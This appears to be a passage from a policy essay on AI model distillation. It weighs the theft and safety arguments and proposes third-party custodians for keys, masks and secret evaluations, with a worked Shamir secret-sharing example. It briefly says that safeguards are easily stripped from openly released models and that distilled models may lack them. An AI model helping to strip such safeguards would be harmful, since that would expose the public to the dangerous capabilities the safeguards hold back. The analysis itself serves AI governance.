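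Critics object first to the word "theft". Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and Bouchard notes that many laboratories benefit from similar techniques while criticizing competitors for using them. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if copyright does not protect AI outputs. Slashdot (2026) reports in *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about distillation and suggested that American developers might have their own distillation regime.

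The safety argument needs a separate answer because it could be right even if distillation is legal. Safety depends on what the new model can do and who can use it. If MiniMax had paid for every exchange with Anthropic's permission and then published the same model, the model would be just as dangerous. If MiniMax had instead distilled Claude without permission and kept the result private behind strong safeguards, Anthropic would have the same commercial complaint, but the public would face much less risk.

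Anthropic's point about lost safeguards is plausible, since the distillation campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. But its post doesn't report any tests of the distilled models' safeguards. Safeguards would also matter little in an open release, because people could easily remove them.

The stronger concern is that distillation spreads dangerous abilities sooner. According to an American developer cited by the House committees, the Zhipu model that worries them builds cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If distillation shortened that gap, defenders had less time to prepare. However, the comparison does not show how much of the Zhipu model's ability came from distillation, and a ban on unauthorized distillation would not stop a company from developing the same ability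 on its own.

Some countermeasures help both owners and the public. Closing networks of fraudulent accounts protects Anthropic's business and cuts off resellers of the kind that, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency, supply attackers. Others burden harmless users. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic began restricting customers' ability to change the earlier parts of a conversation, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. The restriction may hinder safety researchers who edit conversations to see how a model reacts.

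### Keys and tests held by a third party

Several of these conflicts arise because one company holds the secret, writes the rules and judges the result. Ownership researchers have proposed dividing these roles, though mainly to settle disputes between companies. Xiong, Wu and colleagues' iSeal relies on a registration authority and a judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' work on false claims supports letting a judge choose the test inputs.

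A similar authority could hold the mask for a model that resists fine-tuning. Software companies have long used escrow, in which a third party keeps a program's source code and gives it to customers if the company fails. An escrow agent for masks could release one to the charity that wants to repair an abandoned chatbot. The owner could no longer refuse critics, provided the contract set out who qualifies.

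No single custodian would need to have the whole secret. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret s is hidden in a curve:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

A secret number s can be split among five custodians by choosing random numbers a and b and giving each custodian one of the values f(1) to f(5), where f(x) = s + ax + bx². Any three custodians can combine their shares to find s, but two learn nothing about it. If s is 7, a is 2 and b is 1, the first three shares are 10, 15 and 22, and 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 gives 7. (Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number.) For a mask, the secret would be the key to an encrypted copy. The custodians might be the developer, a university, a government institute, a hospital group and a consumer organization, so that neither the developer nor the government could decide alone.

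An independent laboratory could also hold a set of dangerous questions, run them on a model before release and publish only the scores. Keeping the questions secret would prevent developers from training for the exact questions and attackers from using them as a manual. An organization with legal permission to hold images of child abuse might be able to test a protection that the developer cannot legally test itself. Casper and colleagues call for standard evaluations and open reporting of results, which would make such tests easier to compare.

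The research also covers ways to avoid handing over all the weights during a trial period. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own computers and the developer runs the rest on a server. An independent body could run that server instead and apply agreed rules about access. But attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. The developer could also release the model in encrypted form and encrypt each input, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

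Cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model could replace some of this trust, if the computation needed to produce them fell far enough. Casper and colleagues point out that someone would also have to build the infrastructure to issue, store and verify the certificates.

Custodians would need money, and if developers paid them directly, they might become reluctant to report bad results. A government that controlled enough custodians could demand a mask or suppress a test. Custodians also could not take back a mask after releasing it, so the charity that repaired the chatbot would have to guard the mask as carefully as the developer did.
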